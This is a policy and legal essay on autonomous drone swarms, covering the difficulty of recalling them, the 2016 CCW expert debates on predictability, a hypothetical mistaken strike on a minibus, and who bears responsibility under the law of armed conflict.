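Suppose each of 100 drones has a 60 per cent chance of receiving a stop order, about the share of messages that got through in the outdoor collision tests described earlier. If the operator sends the order once, about 40 drones carry on. If the operator sends it five times, one drone on average still misses every one, and the chance that all 100 stop is only 36 per cent. Sending it ten times raises that chance to 99 per cent. These figures assume that each loss is independent, but a drone behind a building may miss all ten. Asking the drones to confirm helps, though if one doesn't answer, the operator can't tell whether the order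 or the reply was lost.

A swarm that has only partly stopped can be worse than a single machine that fails to stop. If the units are designed to take over from lost neighbours, those that missed the stop order may treat the stopped units as lost and take over their targets. A designer can reduce this risk by having each unit pass the order on to its neighbours, and by making the order cancel the task as well as halt movement.

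Delay also limits an operator's control. With delays of ten seconds each way, as in the experiment by Walker and colleagues, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would be 200 metres past the place where the operator saw it when the order arrived.

The effect of a stop command depends on the machine. A ground robot can stand still, but it may block a road, as happened in San Francisco. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs out, but if it switches off its motors it falls on whatever is below. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so at best it can circle. A stop command therefore has to send the machines somewhere safe, and a hundred drones that all fly home at once may collide. The OFFSET planners divided the town into regions and launched the drones for each region separately to reduce the risk of collisions on the way out and back. Waymo told its cars to pull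 over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

To limit the harm from lost links, a designer can give each unit permission to act for only a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, and have the operator's station keep renewing it. If the operator ends the renewals, every properly working unit stops within a minute, even if it never received a stop order. This limit holds for any number of units. The units still need a safe way to stop, and a minute is far too long if one is about to strike.

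Such a limit also lets an enemy stop the swarm by jamming its radio. Armed forces want their machines to cope with jamming, and *GURU* reports that an American programme called CODE tested teams of aircraft under one commander without communications or satellite navigation. But aircraft that can finish a mission without a radio link can do so even when their commander wants to call it off. Letting the swarm act for longer without renewed permission makes it harder to stop by jamming, but also lengthens the time during which nobody can recall it.

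## What experts said about interacting systems and swarms in 2016

An operator who can't follow every unit in a swarm, and may not be able to recall them all, depends on knowing beforehand what the swarm will do. In 2016 diplomats, engineers and campaigners argued about whether anyone could predict what autonomous weapons would do. Few of them discussed swarms specifically, and much of what they said about predictability concerned single machines.

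### The Geneva meeting and the discussions around it

From 11 to 15 April 2016, states gathered in Geneva under the CCW for a third informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). LAWS is the treaty's term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states had not agreed on a definition. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published the meeting's mandate to "discuss further the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The meeting could recommend further work by consensus but could not make rules. Its chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, would also write a report in his personal capacity, which no state had to endorse.

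Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, counted 94 participating countries and 34 invited speakers. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban, but her session-by-session record also covers the ban's opponents. The programme published by UNODA scheduled "predictability" for Tuesday morning, along with "autonomy" and "critical functions" (selecting and attacking targets), as concepts that would help define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It did not list swarms or interactions between weapons.

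The invited experts addressed all the delegations in formal panels, while others spoke only outside these sessions. At lunchtime on 11 April, the UN research institute UNIDIR held a side event on risk, where John Borrie, Heather Roff, Paul Scharre and Wendell Wallach spoke. On 15 and 16 March, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had brought 20 states and 14 individual experts together in Versoix, Switzerland. That meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Most of the remarks in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) are therefore unattributed, though some talks, such as Ludovic Righetti's on emerging technology, appear under their speakers' names. Scharre and UNIDIR also published papers that year, which had room for fuller arguments than a ten-minute talk.

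### Wallach's case that reliability is not enough

Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, spoke in the formal session on predictability. The published text of his argument, *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), starts with reliability, which engineers can measure by testing a weapon and watching it perform in the field. He thinks reliability is no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines and that they must also be predictable, meaning that within the tasks they were designed for, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result".

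This is close to reliability as engineers define it. The main difference is how well anyone can state the conditions. Engineers can learn how often a shell explodes from a thousand test firings, because a shell does much the same thing on a battlefield as on a range. They learn less from testing a machine that chooses its actions based on its surroundings. Wallach accepts that predictability comes in degrees and can in theory be expressed as a probability, so he isn't demanding certainty.

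He then classes autonomous systems as *complex adaptive systems*, which occasionally act unpredictably and reorganise themselves at tipping points. They can also have emergent properties that are hard or impossible to explain. Some of their failures come from human error or design flaws, and others are what Perrow called normal accidents. People may also misjudge how likely a rare event is, or never think of it.

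According to Wallach, only exhaustive testing, which is very expensive or impossible, could show whether such a system will behave in an uncertain way. Testers have to start again after each corrected error or new feature, because either can change the system's behaviour, and they can never finish if the system keeps learning in the field.

His most persuasive point is about updates. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 missions without a failure to show that a weapon fails in at most one mission in 1,000. If the weapon gets new software every month and each update could affect anything, they need about 36,000 missions a year.

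Testers can prove some limits on a system's behaviour without trying every case, such as that a drone always turns back at the edge of an area. After an update, they can check that nothing the proof relies on has changed. Not every autonomous weapon is a complex adaptive system, either. A speaker at the ICRC meeting described C-RAM, a gun system that defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. It has some autonomy in choosing and attacking targets, but a commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. The speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. Another speaker said that missile defences of this kind had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. A narrow task therefore doesn't rule out errors, but it makes them easier to anticipate.

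Wallach's description fits swarms better than it fits most single weapons, although he does not mention swarms in his text. The ten drones near Bordeaux had a literal tipping point at a particular setting of their alignment rule.

### From unpredictable risk to a broad ban

Wallach measures risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its consequences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autonomous nuclear missile has a one in a million chance per mission of a failure that kills 100,000 people, and an armed drone has a one in a hundred chance of a failure that kills two. The missile's expected toll is 0.1 deaths per mission and the drone's is 0.02, so the missile is five times as risky even though it fails 10,000 times less often. This supports Wallach's demand that states prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads.

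He also calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can change their own programming. His argument about retesting supports this only for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because engineers can train a neural network, freeze it and then test it. A speaker at the ICRC meeting suggested another compromise, letting a weapon adapt some functions while its programming or hardware strictly limits others.

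Wallach concludes that states should adopt a prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions, and that the question left for them is how broad to make it. His formula doesn't justify a prohibition by itself, because under it a short-range weapon with a small warhead has a far lower risk than a nuclear missile. He points out that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants or escalate a conflict, but he doesn't compare this with weapons that people aim, which will also do both.

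Wallach's observation that anyone can add lethal autonomy to any weapon system is a better reason for a broad ban. If so, a list of banned weapons could soon be out of date. But this argument is about how to write a lasting treaty, and it would apply even if autonomous weapons were quite predictable. Wallach bases his conclusion on legal and ethical objections as well as on predictability.

### Scharre on how much damage a failure can do

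The comparison missing from Wallach's talk is the subject of a report published two months earlier by Scharre (2016), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, assumes that an autonomous weapon works lawfully under most conditions. He asks how its failures would differ from those of a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator approves each target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

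1. Operators control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do, including when it will fail, and by correcting it if it goes wrong.
2. The risk of losing control depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does.
3. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is in its surroundings, and on how long the system runs before someone corrects it.
4. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement, so its operator can stop it early. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.
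5. Weapons of the same type can share a fault, so many could fail at once.
6. Better design, testing and training make failures rarer, but can't eliminate them in complex, tightly coupled systems.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different degree of risk". He wants armed forces to weigh that risk against the weapons' military value, and to combine human and machine decisions whenever possible.

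Suppose a faulty weapon carries 20 rounds and fires at a wrong target every ten seconds. If an operator has to approve each shot and sees the problem after the first, the weapon hits one wrong target. If a supervisor needs a minute to notice and intervene, it hits six. If nobody can intervene, it hits 20, and a hundred weapons with the same fault would hit 2,000.

The jump from 20 to 2,000 comes from a common-cause failure, which doesn't require the weapons to interact. Any large fleet with common software therefore risks what Scharre calls "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Swarming can add to this risk, because a faulty unit may also mislead units that don't have the fault.

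Scharre's preferred safeguard, having a person approve each attack, is also harder to use with a swarm, because one person can't judge a hundred attacks quickly. A commander in a hurry might approve them all without looking, which would make the swarm effectively autonomous. Scharre's first point suggests that if people can't correct a swarm in time, they have to use it only where they can predict its behavior well enough, for example in an area without civilians.

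### The "flash war" argument

At the UNIDIR side event on 11 April, Scharre gave a talk called "Flash War: Autonomous weapons and strategic stability". UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites the talk for the comparison with financial flash crashes and for the possible results of autonomous weapons failures, including unintended escalation in a crisis.

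Together with Scharre's later point that battlefields lack circuit breakers, this suggests that a crisis could turn violent even if neither government decided to attack. The weapons of rival states would react to one another without having been tested together. They would act faster than commanders could follow, and nobody could pause both sides.

The 2010 crash among trading programs supports the first two premises fairly well. The premise about speed is weaker for drones because they have to fly into position before they can act. The argument also covers only how shooting could start by accident, not how it would lead to war. If two patrols shoot down six of each other's drones in 20 seconds, both governments still have hours to decide whether to retaliate.

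After an accidental clash, what each government decides may depend on whether it believes the other's explanation. A government whose software started the shooting would say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. The losses matter too, since it is easier to forgive the loss of six drones than the loss of a ship and its crew. Scharre therefore makes a good case that accidental clashes are possible, but a weaker one that they would become wars.

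According to Wareham, India's delegation raised a similar worry in the security session on 15 April. It saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if evenly matched opponents used LAWS.

### Borrie and UNIDIR on accidents

Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, wanted delegates to think about weapons that don't work as intended. According to the invitation to the side event, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the debate about risk had mostly concerned the legal and ethical problems of weapons that work as intended. In the slides for his talk, *Unintentional risks*, Borrie (2016) defines unintentional risks as those that arise if LAWS "do not behave in ways intended by their designers and operators". He asks whether anyone had mapped these risks systematically, and whether "meaningful human control", the phrase many people at the talks used for the control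 humans should keep, has a safety dimension. The slides contain no estimates. He also spoke about unintentional risks and "system accidents" in a formal panel on 15 April.

UNIDIR's safety paper, published later that year, gives a fuller answer in five observations. The first is Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Operators may reject correct information that doesn't fit their idea of how such a system works, as they did at Three Mile Island. Someone supervising a swarm could make the same mistake, for example by assuming that a dense cluster on the map is a display error. UNIDIR first says that "at least some" autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, but later says that autonomous weapons in general are likely to be.

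The paper then argues that machine learning makes hidden interactions more dangerous, because even the people who run a trained network don't fully understand what it has learned. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how such systems behave. That claim is now too strong, since researchers can prove some properties of some networks. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and for a network meant to recognize soldiers, nobody can write down exactly which images show one.

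Safety also competes with other goals. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though the operator then can't see what the weapons are doing or stop them. UNIDIR adds that commanders presumably won't want their weapons to be too predictable, because that would help the enemy counter them. This applies especially to swarms. However, a weapon can be hard for the enemy to predict without being equally hard for its owner to predict. If each drone picks at random from ten routes the commander has approved, nobody knows which one it will take, but the commander knows every place it might fly over.

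The fourth observation is that backups can cause accidents, as Perrow had argued. Delegates in Geneva had discussed using people and machines as backups for each other. UNIDIR doubts that either backup will work reliably, because the operators are likely to have a very incomplete picture of what the machine is doing.

People's values and biases influence how they design and use autonomous weapons. Designers decide how much testing is enough. Operators tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and most people overestimate how well they understand how things work. UNIDIR concludes that teams of humans and machines, which Scharre preferred, would probably not be enough on their own to prevent lethal accidents.

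UNIDIR's paper outlines several policies for states. They could ban autonomous weapons, or suspend their introduction until they agree on safety standards, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the weapons. UNIDIR thought the prospects for either seemed "dim". States could also develop technical standards for testing and verification or, at the very least, include accidents in their talks.

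These accounts agree, but they are not independent. UNIDIR thanks fourteen attendees of an April 2016 expert meeting, including Borrie, Roff, Scharre and Wallach, for contributing to its paper. In his own report, Scharre thanks Borrie for his feedback. The accounts come from one circle of researchers and all draw on Perrow, whose theory is hard to test.

### What speakers said about swarms

On the first afternoon, Markus Höpflinger of armasuisse, part of the Swiss defence department, gave a talk that covered swarms, mobility, endurance and cooperation between humans and machines, according to a one-line summary by Wareham. She describes Roff's talk in the same session as a look at current military technology, with examples of autonomy in critical functions. Leon Kester, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, discussed applications of autonomy, the role of humans, and learning and "self-adaptation".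 Wareham's summaries of Roff's and Kester's talks don't mention swarms, but each is only one sentence long, so the talks may still have covered them.

The next day someone asked Dan Saxon of Leiden University College about one side releasing many autonomous weapons at once. He replied that a number of governments were already working on swarm technology. According to Wareham, Saxon proposed that the CCW consider how far the technology should go before human-machine teamwork "effectively becomes meaningless". The speaker log in UNOG's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) lists four more times that Saxon took the floor after his talk, but not what he said. UNOG, the UN's Geneva office, treats only the sound recording as the official record and does not guarantee the accuracy of its automatic transcripts.

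A rough answer to Saxon's question is that teamwork in choosing targets can become meaningless with quite a small swarm. If a swarm finds 20 possible targets a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the person can judge only two of them in that minute. The other 18 must wait, or the swarm attacks them without human judgement. Teamwork can remain meaningful with a much larger swarm if people choose the targets before launch and the units only work out how to reach them.

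The fullest argument about swarms came from Noel Sharkey, who spoke from the floor on 14 April for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and other experts that belongs to the campaign for a ban. In the statement published by ICRAC (2016), he says it would be foolhardy to expect wars in which autonomous weapons attack one at a time.

Armed forces see swarms as a way for one person to control many weapons, but that person can only observe and perhaps control the group, and can't examine individual attacks. Sharkey finds it extremely difficult to see how this kind of control could be meaningful. He is right if the swarm chooses its own targets in flight. His argument is weaker if people have examined each target before launch and the swarm can't switch to others, though even then a bus full of civilians may arrive at the target after launch.

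The other argument concerns swarms that fight each other. Each side must keep its programs secret, because revealing them would make its swarm vulnerable. Competition between unknown programs leads to "unpredictable and unanticipated behavior", and ICRAC calls this a fact and not a theory. Sharkey concludes that it is "absolutely impossible" to guarantee that such swarms will comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and that no weapons review can test for compliance.

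The premises are sound, but "unpredictable" is too broad. Nobody can predict how a fight between two swarms will go without knowing both programs, but some limits on a swarm's behavior still hold because they depend on only one program. If each drone's weapon works only inside a stretch of sea that civilians have left, an enemy swarm can't make it fire elsewhere without feeding the drone a false position or breaking the weapon's lock. Such a limit helps much less in a city, because a boundary on a map can't distinguish fighters from civilians or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, as the law requires attackers to do.

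No weapon meets the standard of a "guarantee". Any missile may encounter a secret enemy jammer that reviewers couldn't test it against. Reviewers can test a swarm against many simulated opponents, including ones designed to make it fail, but they may miss behaviour that a real enemy discovers. Sharkey's argument is strongest as a reason not to let swarms choose targets near civilians, and weaker as evidence that every use of a swarm is too unpredictable.

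No state seems to have answered him. Apart from ICRAC, only China and Pakistan spoke in that session's discussion. Wareham records that China asked a question and Pakistan made a statement about whether the CCW was the right forum for security issues. But the chair's report did mention interaction. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, covered Biontino's presentation of it to a preparatory meeting on 1 September. She writes that the report highlights the unpredictability of LAWS, "particularly in their interaction with each other".

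### The states that trusted law and testing

Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient, according to Wareham. The United Kingdom saw no need for a ban as long as states made sure they could use a weapon lawfully before approving it. It relied on the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

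The American delegation said that a review has to ensure that a weapon with autonomous functions is "sufficiently predictable and reliable", and Israel set almost the same goal. Both agreed with Wallach that predictability matters but disagreed with him about whether a state can establish it. They also mentioned possible benefits that are missing from his argument, with the United States citing better precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel citing humanitarian advantages.

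Some invited experts also treated the problem as one of good engineering and procedure. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that complex autonomous weapons would need reliable software and suitable doctrine, manuals and training. Christopher Ford of the US Naval War College suggested questions that reviewers could ask about autonomy and testing.

A speaker at the ICRC meeting made probably the best argument for relying on existing law. He said that highly automated weapons remain predictable because users restrict the weapons' tasks and where they operate. If nobody can reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with the law, it is potentially "unlawfully autonomous". On this view, the law already forbids the weapons that worried Wallach, so states don't need a new treaty to ban them. But each state judges for itself what it can reasonably predict.

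Another example from that meeting was a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route. A review could miss the damage the robot might do by driving through a village on the way. Swarms add a similar problem. A review might approve a drone that carries a small charge and is allowed to attack a particular bridge. If ten of these drones all decide to attack it at the same moment, the blast may also destroy the houses beside it, even though each drone has kept within its limits. Reviewers therefore have to set limits for the group as well.

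Other delegations doubted that reviews were adequate. According to Wareham, China criticised the "deficiencies" of reviews as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", India observed that not all states carry them out, and New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to analyse violations. Article 36 (2016), a campaign organisation named after the provision, welcomed efforts to improve reviews but argued that they were an insufficient response to LAWS.

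In Wareham's record, none of the states that defended reviews explained how to test a weapon against an enemy's secret program. That doesn't show they had no answer, because the debate on reviews took place on Wednesday, the day before Sharkey made his statement.

Disagreement about definitions may also have kept swarms out of the discussion. The British delegation defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one capable of "understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent", and wanted to exclude existing highly automated weapons. Units that follow simple local rules don't understand intent, so a swarm of them could fall outside the British definition even if it selected and attacked targets in ways its owner hadn't foreseen. The French definition would be more likely to include it, because France described a weapon that moves, selects and engages targets without human help and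 adapts to its surroundings, and said that it "won't be entirely predictable".

### What the recommendations left out

On the last afternoon, states agreed to the chair's fourth draft of recommendations for the treaty's review conference in December. Under this draft, states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which would make the talks formal. Russia called more formal discussions premature because views at the meeting had differed so much.

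According to Wareham, the recommendations proposed that the group identify the characteristics of LAWS, work out a definition, and consider compliance with international law, ethical questions, regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations. Wareham's list does not include predictability, accidents, swarms or interaction between weapons.

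A delegation could still raise interacting systems and swarms. A flash war would plainly affect global security, and the recommendations also stress the importance of views on "appropriate human involvement", a compromise between meaningful human control and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Richard Moyes of Article 36 had told the meeting that meaningful human control requires predictable and reliable technology, so a delegation could bring up predictability as part of human involvement. But the phrase focuses on the relation between a person and a weapon, so a delegation that wanted to discuss how one weapon affects another would first have to explain the connection.

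The consultations on the draft were off the record, so the omission doesn't show that any state objected to these topics. States may have thought them too technical for a one-page compromise. The list has lasted, however. When states renewed the expert group's work in 2023, they required it to adhere to the 2016 recommendations, and their 2024 decision on the 2025 sessions referred to that requirement, according to UNODA.

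## Who answers for what a swarm does

The 2016 recommendations proposed that states consider how autonomous weapons could comply with international law. Compliance includes answering for mistakes, and a swarm can make a fatal mistake without any of its units breaking down.

### A strike with nothing broken

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends 40 drones to destroy mobile rocket launchers in a valley. Each drone carries a camera, a small warhead and the same recognition software. When a drone sees a vehicle, it estimates the probability that the vehicle is a launcher and sends the estimate to nearby drones, which pass it on. Each drone combines the estimates it receives as if every one came from a separate sighting. Once the combined probability exceeds 95 per cent, the nearest drone attacks.

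Two drones in a swarm of 40 see a minibus with long metal pipes on its roof, and each estimates a 70 per cent probability that it is a launcher. If launchers and other vehicles are equally common, one such report gives odds of 7 to 3. Two independent reports give odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent, and four give 2,401 to 81, or 97 per cent. A third drone receives each report by two routes, counts four sightings instead of two, and attacks. All 40 drones have followed their rules. A drone on its own would have stayed at 70 per cent and flown on.

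The commander could not have foreseen that this particular minibus would be involved, but could have found out whether civilians use the valley road. An operating manual would not normally explain how the drones count reports, so whether the commander could have foreseen this kind of mistake depends on what the manufacturer said about it.

The programmer was better placed to prevent the error. Engineers who combine reports from several sensors know that the same report must not count twice, and they can prevent double counting by labelling each sighting. A programmer could also have asked what happens if two drones make the same mistake, though none would have thought of pipes on a minibus. But the person who wrote the recognition software may never have met the person who wrote the rule for combining reports, and each piece may have passed its own tests.

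The manufacturer can test the swarm's parts together. If 300 test missions produce no wrong strike, the failure rate may still be as high as 1 per cent, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a commander who flies 100 missions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike. The manufacturer can't predict which mission will go wrong, but it can give the commander this figure and the conditions of the tests. The state that buys the swarm can make the same calculation for a whole war, in which some wrong strikes would be almost certain.

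How foreseeable the event was therefore depends on how we describe it. Several people could have predicted that the swarm would sooner or later hit a civilian vehicle, even though nobody could have predicted that it would hit this minibus that morning.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine only to the extent that they can know and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly answer for what such a machine does, and that society must either do without these machines or accept the gap.

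Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, he reasons that:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of civilians.
2. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets in ways that its makers and users cannot fully predict or control.
3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for these choices, especially if they warned the users about the weapon's limits.
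4. It is equally unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine the choice.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. No candidates remain, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The valley drones do not learn, so Matthias's argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Their unexpected behavior comes from interactions between fixed rules, which engineers can test before launch, so the responsibility gap is narrower.

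Sparrow's fourth step is the one to question, because people often answer for harm they could not predict in detail. We blame drunk drivers, for example, even though they don't know whom they will hit, because they know the kind of risk they are taking. Sparrow considers a similar reply, that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray. But Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for autonomous weapons because they choose their targets, unlike a stray shell.

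This distinction is hard to apply to the minibus. The "choice" was a multiplication followed by a comparison with 95 per cent, and people picked both the formula and the threshold. Sparrow's argument would be stronger for a machine with reasons of its own. For a swarm with fixed rules, it mainly shows that several people share responsibility, each of whom knew only part of the danger.

The first step is also open to doubt. Wars have always included deaths for which nobody was to blame, as when a missile with an undetectable crack falls short. Anyone who accepts that a just war can include such accidents needs a further reason to treat the minibus differently. One possible reason is that the swarm's owner could expect such accidents to recur.

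### What forty units change

With a single autonomous weapon, investigators at least know which machine selected the target. In the valley, one drone fired the warhead, but its estimate was based entirely on other drones' reports, and the two drones that saw the minibus never reached the threshold.

This matters less for blame than it seems to. A drone can't be responsible for anything, so the absence of a deciding drone does not remove a person from the list of suspects. The negotiating text that states discussed under the CCW, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says as much: "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". (GGE stands for the Group of Governmental Experts, which took over the talks after 2016.)

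When no single drone makes the decision, it is harder to find out what went wrong. If each of 40 drones broadcasts once a second and all the others hear it, they receive 936,000 messages in ten minutes. The drones' clocks may differ by more than the time between two messages, so their logs can put messages in the wrong order. The log of the drone that attacked is lost because the drone destroyed itself in the attack.

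Even a perfect record may not show which message caused an attack. Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose six reports had arrived instead of four. Investigators could delete any one of them, replay the calculation and still get a strike, since five reports would also put the estimate above 95 per cent. By this test, no single message caused the attack. The test identifies only the rule that counted repeated reports, because if the drones had discarded repeats, the estimate would have stopped at 84 per cent and they would not have struck the minibus.

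Investigators of a strike by a swarm should spend less effort on finding the message that triggered it and more on finding which rule, setting or group size made it possible. That is easier if the manufacturer preserves the exact software version and the drones send their logs to the ground during the flight, which they cannot do under radio silence.

### Recklessness, state responsibility and strict liability

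Some lawyers doubt that a responsibility gap exists. At the March 2016 meeting in Versoix, Paola Gaeta gave a talk on the "alleged responsibility gap", according to the programme the ICRC published.

One reply to the gap argument is that a commander who knows a swarm may pick civilian targets unforeseeably, and still launches it over a busy road, is reckless because they have knowingly taken an unjustified risk. On this view, the swarm's unpredictability is part of the case against the commander. This applies only if the commander knew about the risk. If the manufacturer kept the 1 per cent figure to itself, the blame shifts to the people who withheld it. And if artillery would probably have killed more people on the same road, sending the swarm may have been the more careful decision.

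Criminal courts may also require more than recklessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a one-in-a-hundred risk falls well short of that. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for some crimes. Command responsibility, under which officers answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, doesn't fit easily either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime.

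A second reply is to hold the state responsible. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even if no single officer can be blamed, and owes compensation if they broke the law of armed conflict. But an attack can kill civilians without breaking that law. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the mistake was honest, the state may owe the families in the minibus nothing.

Strict liability would solve that problem, because the victim would have to prove only that the swarm caused the damage. States already accept this rule for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

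This suits swarms unusually well because a court would only need to know who launched the drones, not which message mattered, although even the launcher could be disputed after two swarms had fought over the same street. The difficulty is political, because states agreed to pay for accidents in peacetime, but few are likely to promise compensation for every mistaken strike in a war. Payment also doesn't establish whether anyone did wrong, which may be what the families most want to know.

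Neha Jain and Robin Geiß spoke about responsibility at the April 2016 talks. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, cites Geiß and other lawyers for the idea that regulating these weapons means managing the risk of breaking the law. Under that approach, much of the question of responsibility shifts to the period before launch, when people decide how much risk to accept.

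### What the law requires an attacker to foresee

The law of armed conflict rarely demands certainty. It compares the harm to civilians that an attacker *expects* with the military advantage that the attacker *anticipates*. The main duties call for different kinds of prediction:

| Duty | What has to be known beforehand in the valley | Prediction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military targets | How often the swarm mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher in surroundings like these | Statistical |
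| Avoid excessive harm to civilians | How many civilians are likely to be near the launchers, and what the warheads will do to them | Statistical, for this place and hour |
| Take feasible precautions | Whether someone can call off a strike, and what the drones can never do if nobody can | A bound, where nobody can intervene |
| Review new weapons | Whether the law would forbid the swarm's use in some or all circumstances | Statistical for the expected conditions, with bounds |

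None of these duties requires predicting each robot's path. A commander doesn't have to know which drone will attack which launcher, just as an artillery officer doesn't have to know where each fragment will land.

A speaker at the ICRC meeting went further and argued that commanders can't meet their obligations if they don't know when, how and where a machine will attack. That standard is too strict if it means knowing the exact moment and spot, but the concern is sound, because an estimate of civilian harm applies to a particular place and time. The estimate becomes less useful as the drones get more freedom to choose both.

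The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to carry soldiers. By the time of the strike, the bus has gone back to carrying civilians, so the attack is wrong even though the machine recognises the bus correctly. Tanks and warships pose much less of this danger because they are military by nature, whoever is using them.

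Swarms also make it harder to decide what counts as one attack. If the whole mission in the valley is a single attack, the commander assesses it once, before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to assess each one, or at least have considered the circumstances in which it could happen. Treating the mission as one attack would let a commander cover 40 strikes over a whole day with one judgement, which is hard to accept in any area where civilians come and go.

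A related problem is that weapon reviews can miss changes to a swarm. Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a system selects targets or what effects it will have. An update to how drones relay messages could create the double counting that killed the people in the minibus, even though it looks like a radio improvement. Doubling the swarm from 40 to 80 drones creates more routes by which a report can return, without changing any individual drone. To catch either change, reviewers would have to treat the swarm as the weapon.

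A machine need not be perfect to pass the test. One speaker at the Versoix meeting recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had to tell civilians from fighters in a split second. The speaker said that people might never be able to predict how a machine would handle that, but that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for more evidence. This is an advantage for cheap drones, because their owner can accept losing a few that wait too long. Waiting would not have saved the minibus, because it only brought in more copies of the same evidence.

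### How much control is meaningful

By 2016, government experts broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, but the ICRC found less clarity about what kind of control was needed and how much. The choice of adjective was still in dispute ten years later, and UNODA's programme for the last expert session in 2026 lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

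The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, it said states should put weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit what the weapons may attack and for how long, and be able to deactivate them in time. It also said the weapons should be unable to change their mission parameters significantly without human involvement.

On the final day of the expert talks, Türkiye said it understood control as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase and as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia wanted to let each state decide the forms of control, in the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, wants to prohibit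 weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, as reported in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The valley swarm would probably satisfy the Turkish reading. The commander authorised the area and the type of target, and the drones stayed within both as far as their software could detect. But no person looked at the minibus. Someone who saw a clear picture might well have recognised the pipes, though one operator can't examine many pictures quickly.

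People also control a swarm through its settings. Raising the threshold from 95 to 98 per cent would have required five reports instead of four, which would have spared the minibus unless another copy arrived, but it would also have let some real launchers escape. Whoever picked 95 per cent decided how many civilians to risk for each launcher destroyed. If a programmer set it as a default and the commander never saw it, someone with no military authority made the most important human judgement in the mission.

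### Rules and negotiations since 2016

The United States has had its own rule since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which covers only American forces. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The 2012 version also called for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which it linked to complex surroundings but not to weapons reacting to one another, the main source of such behaviour in a swarm.

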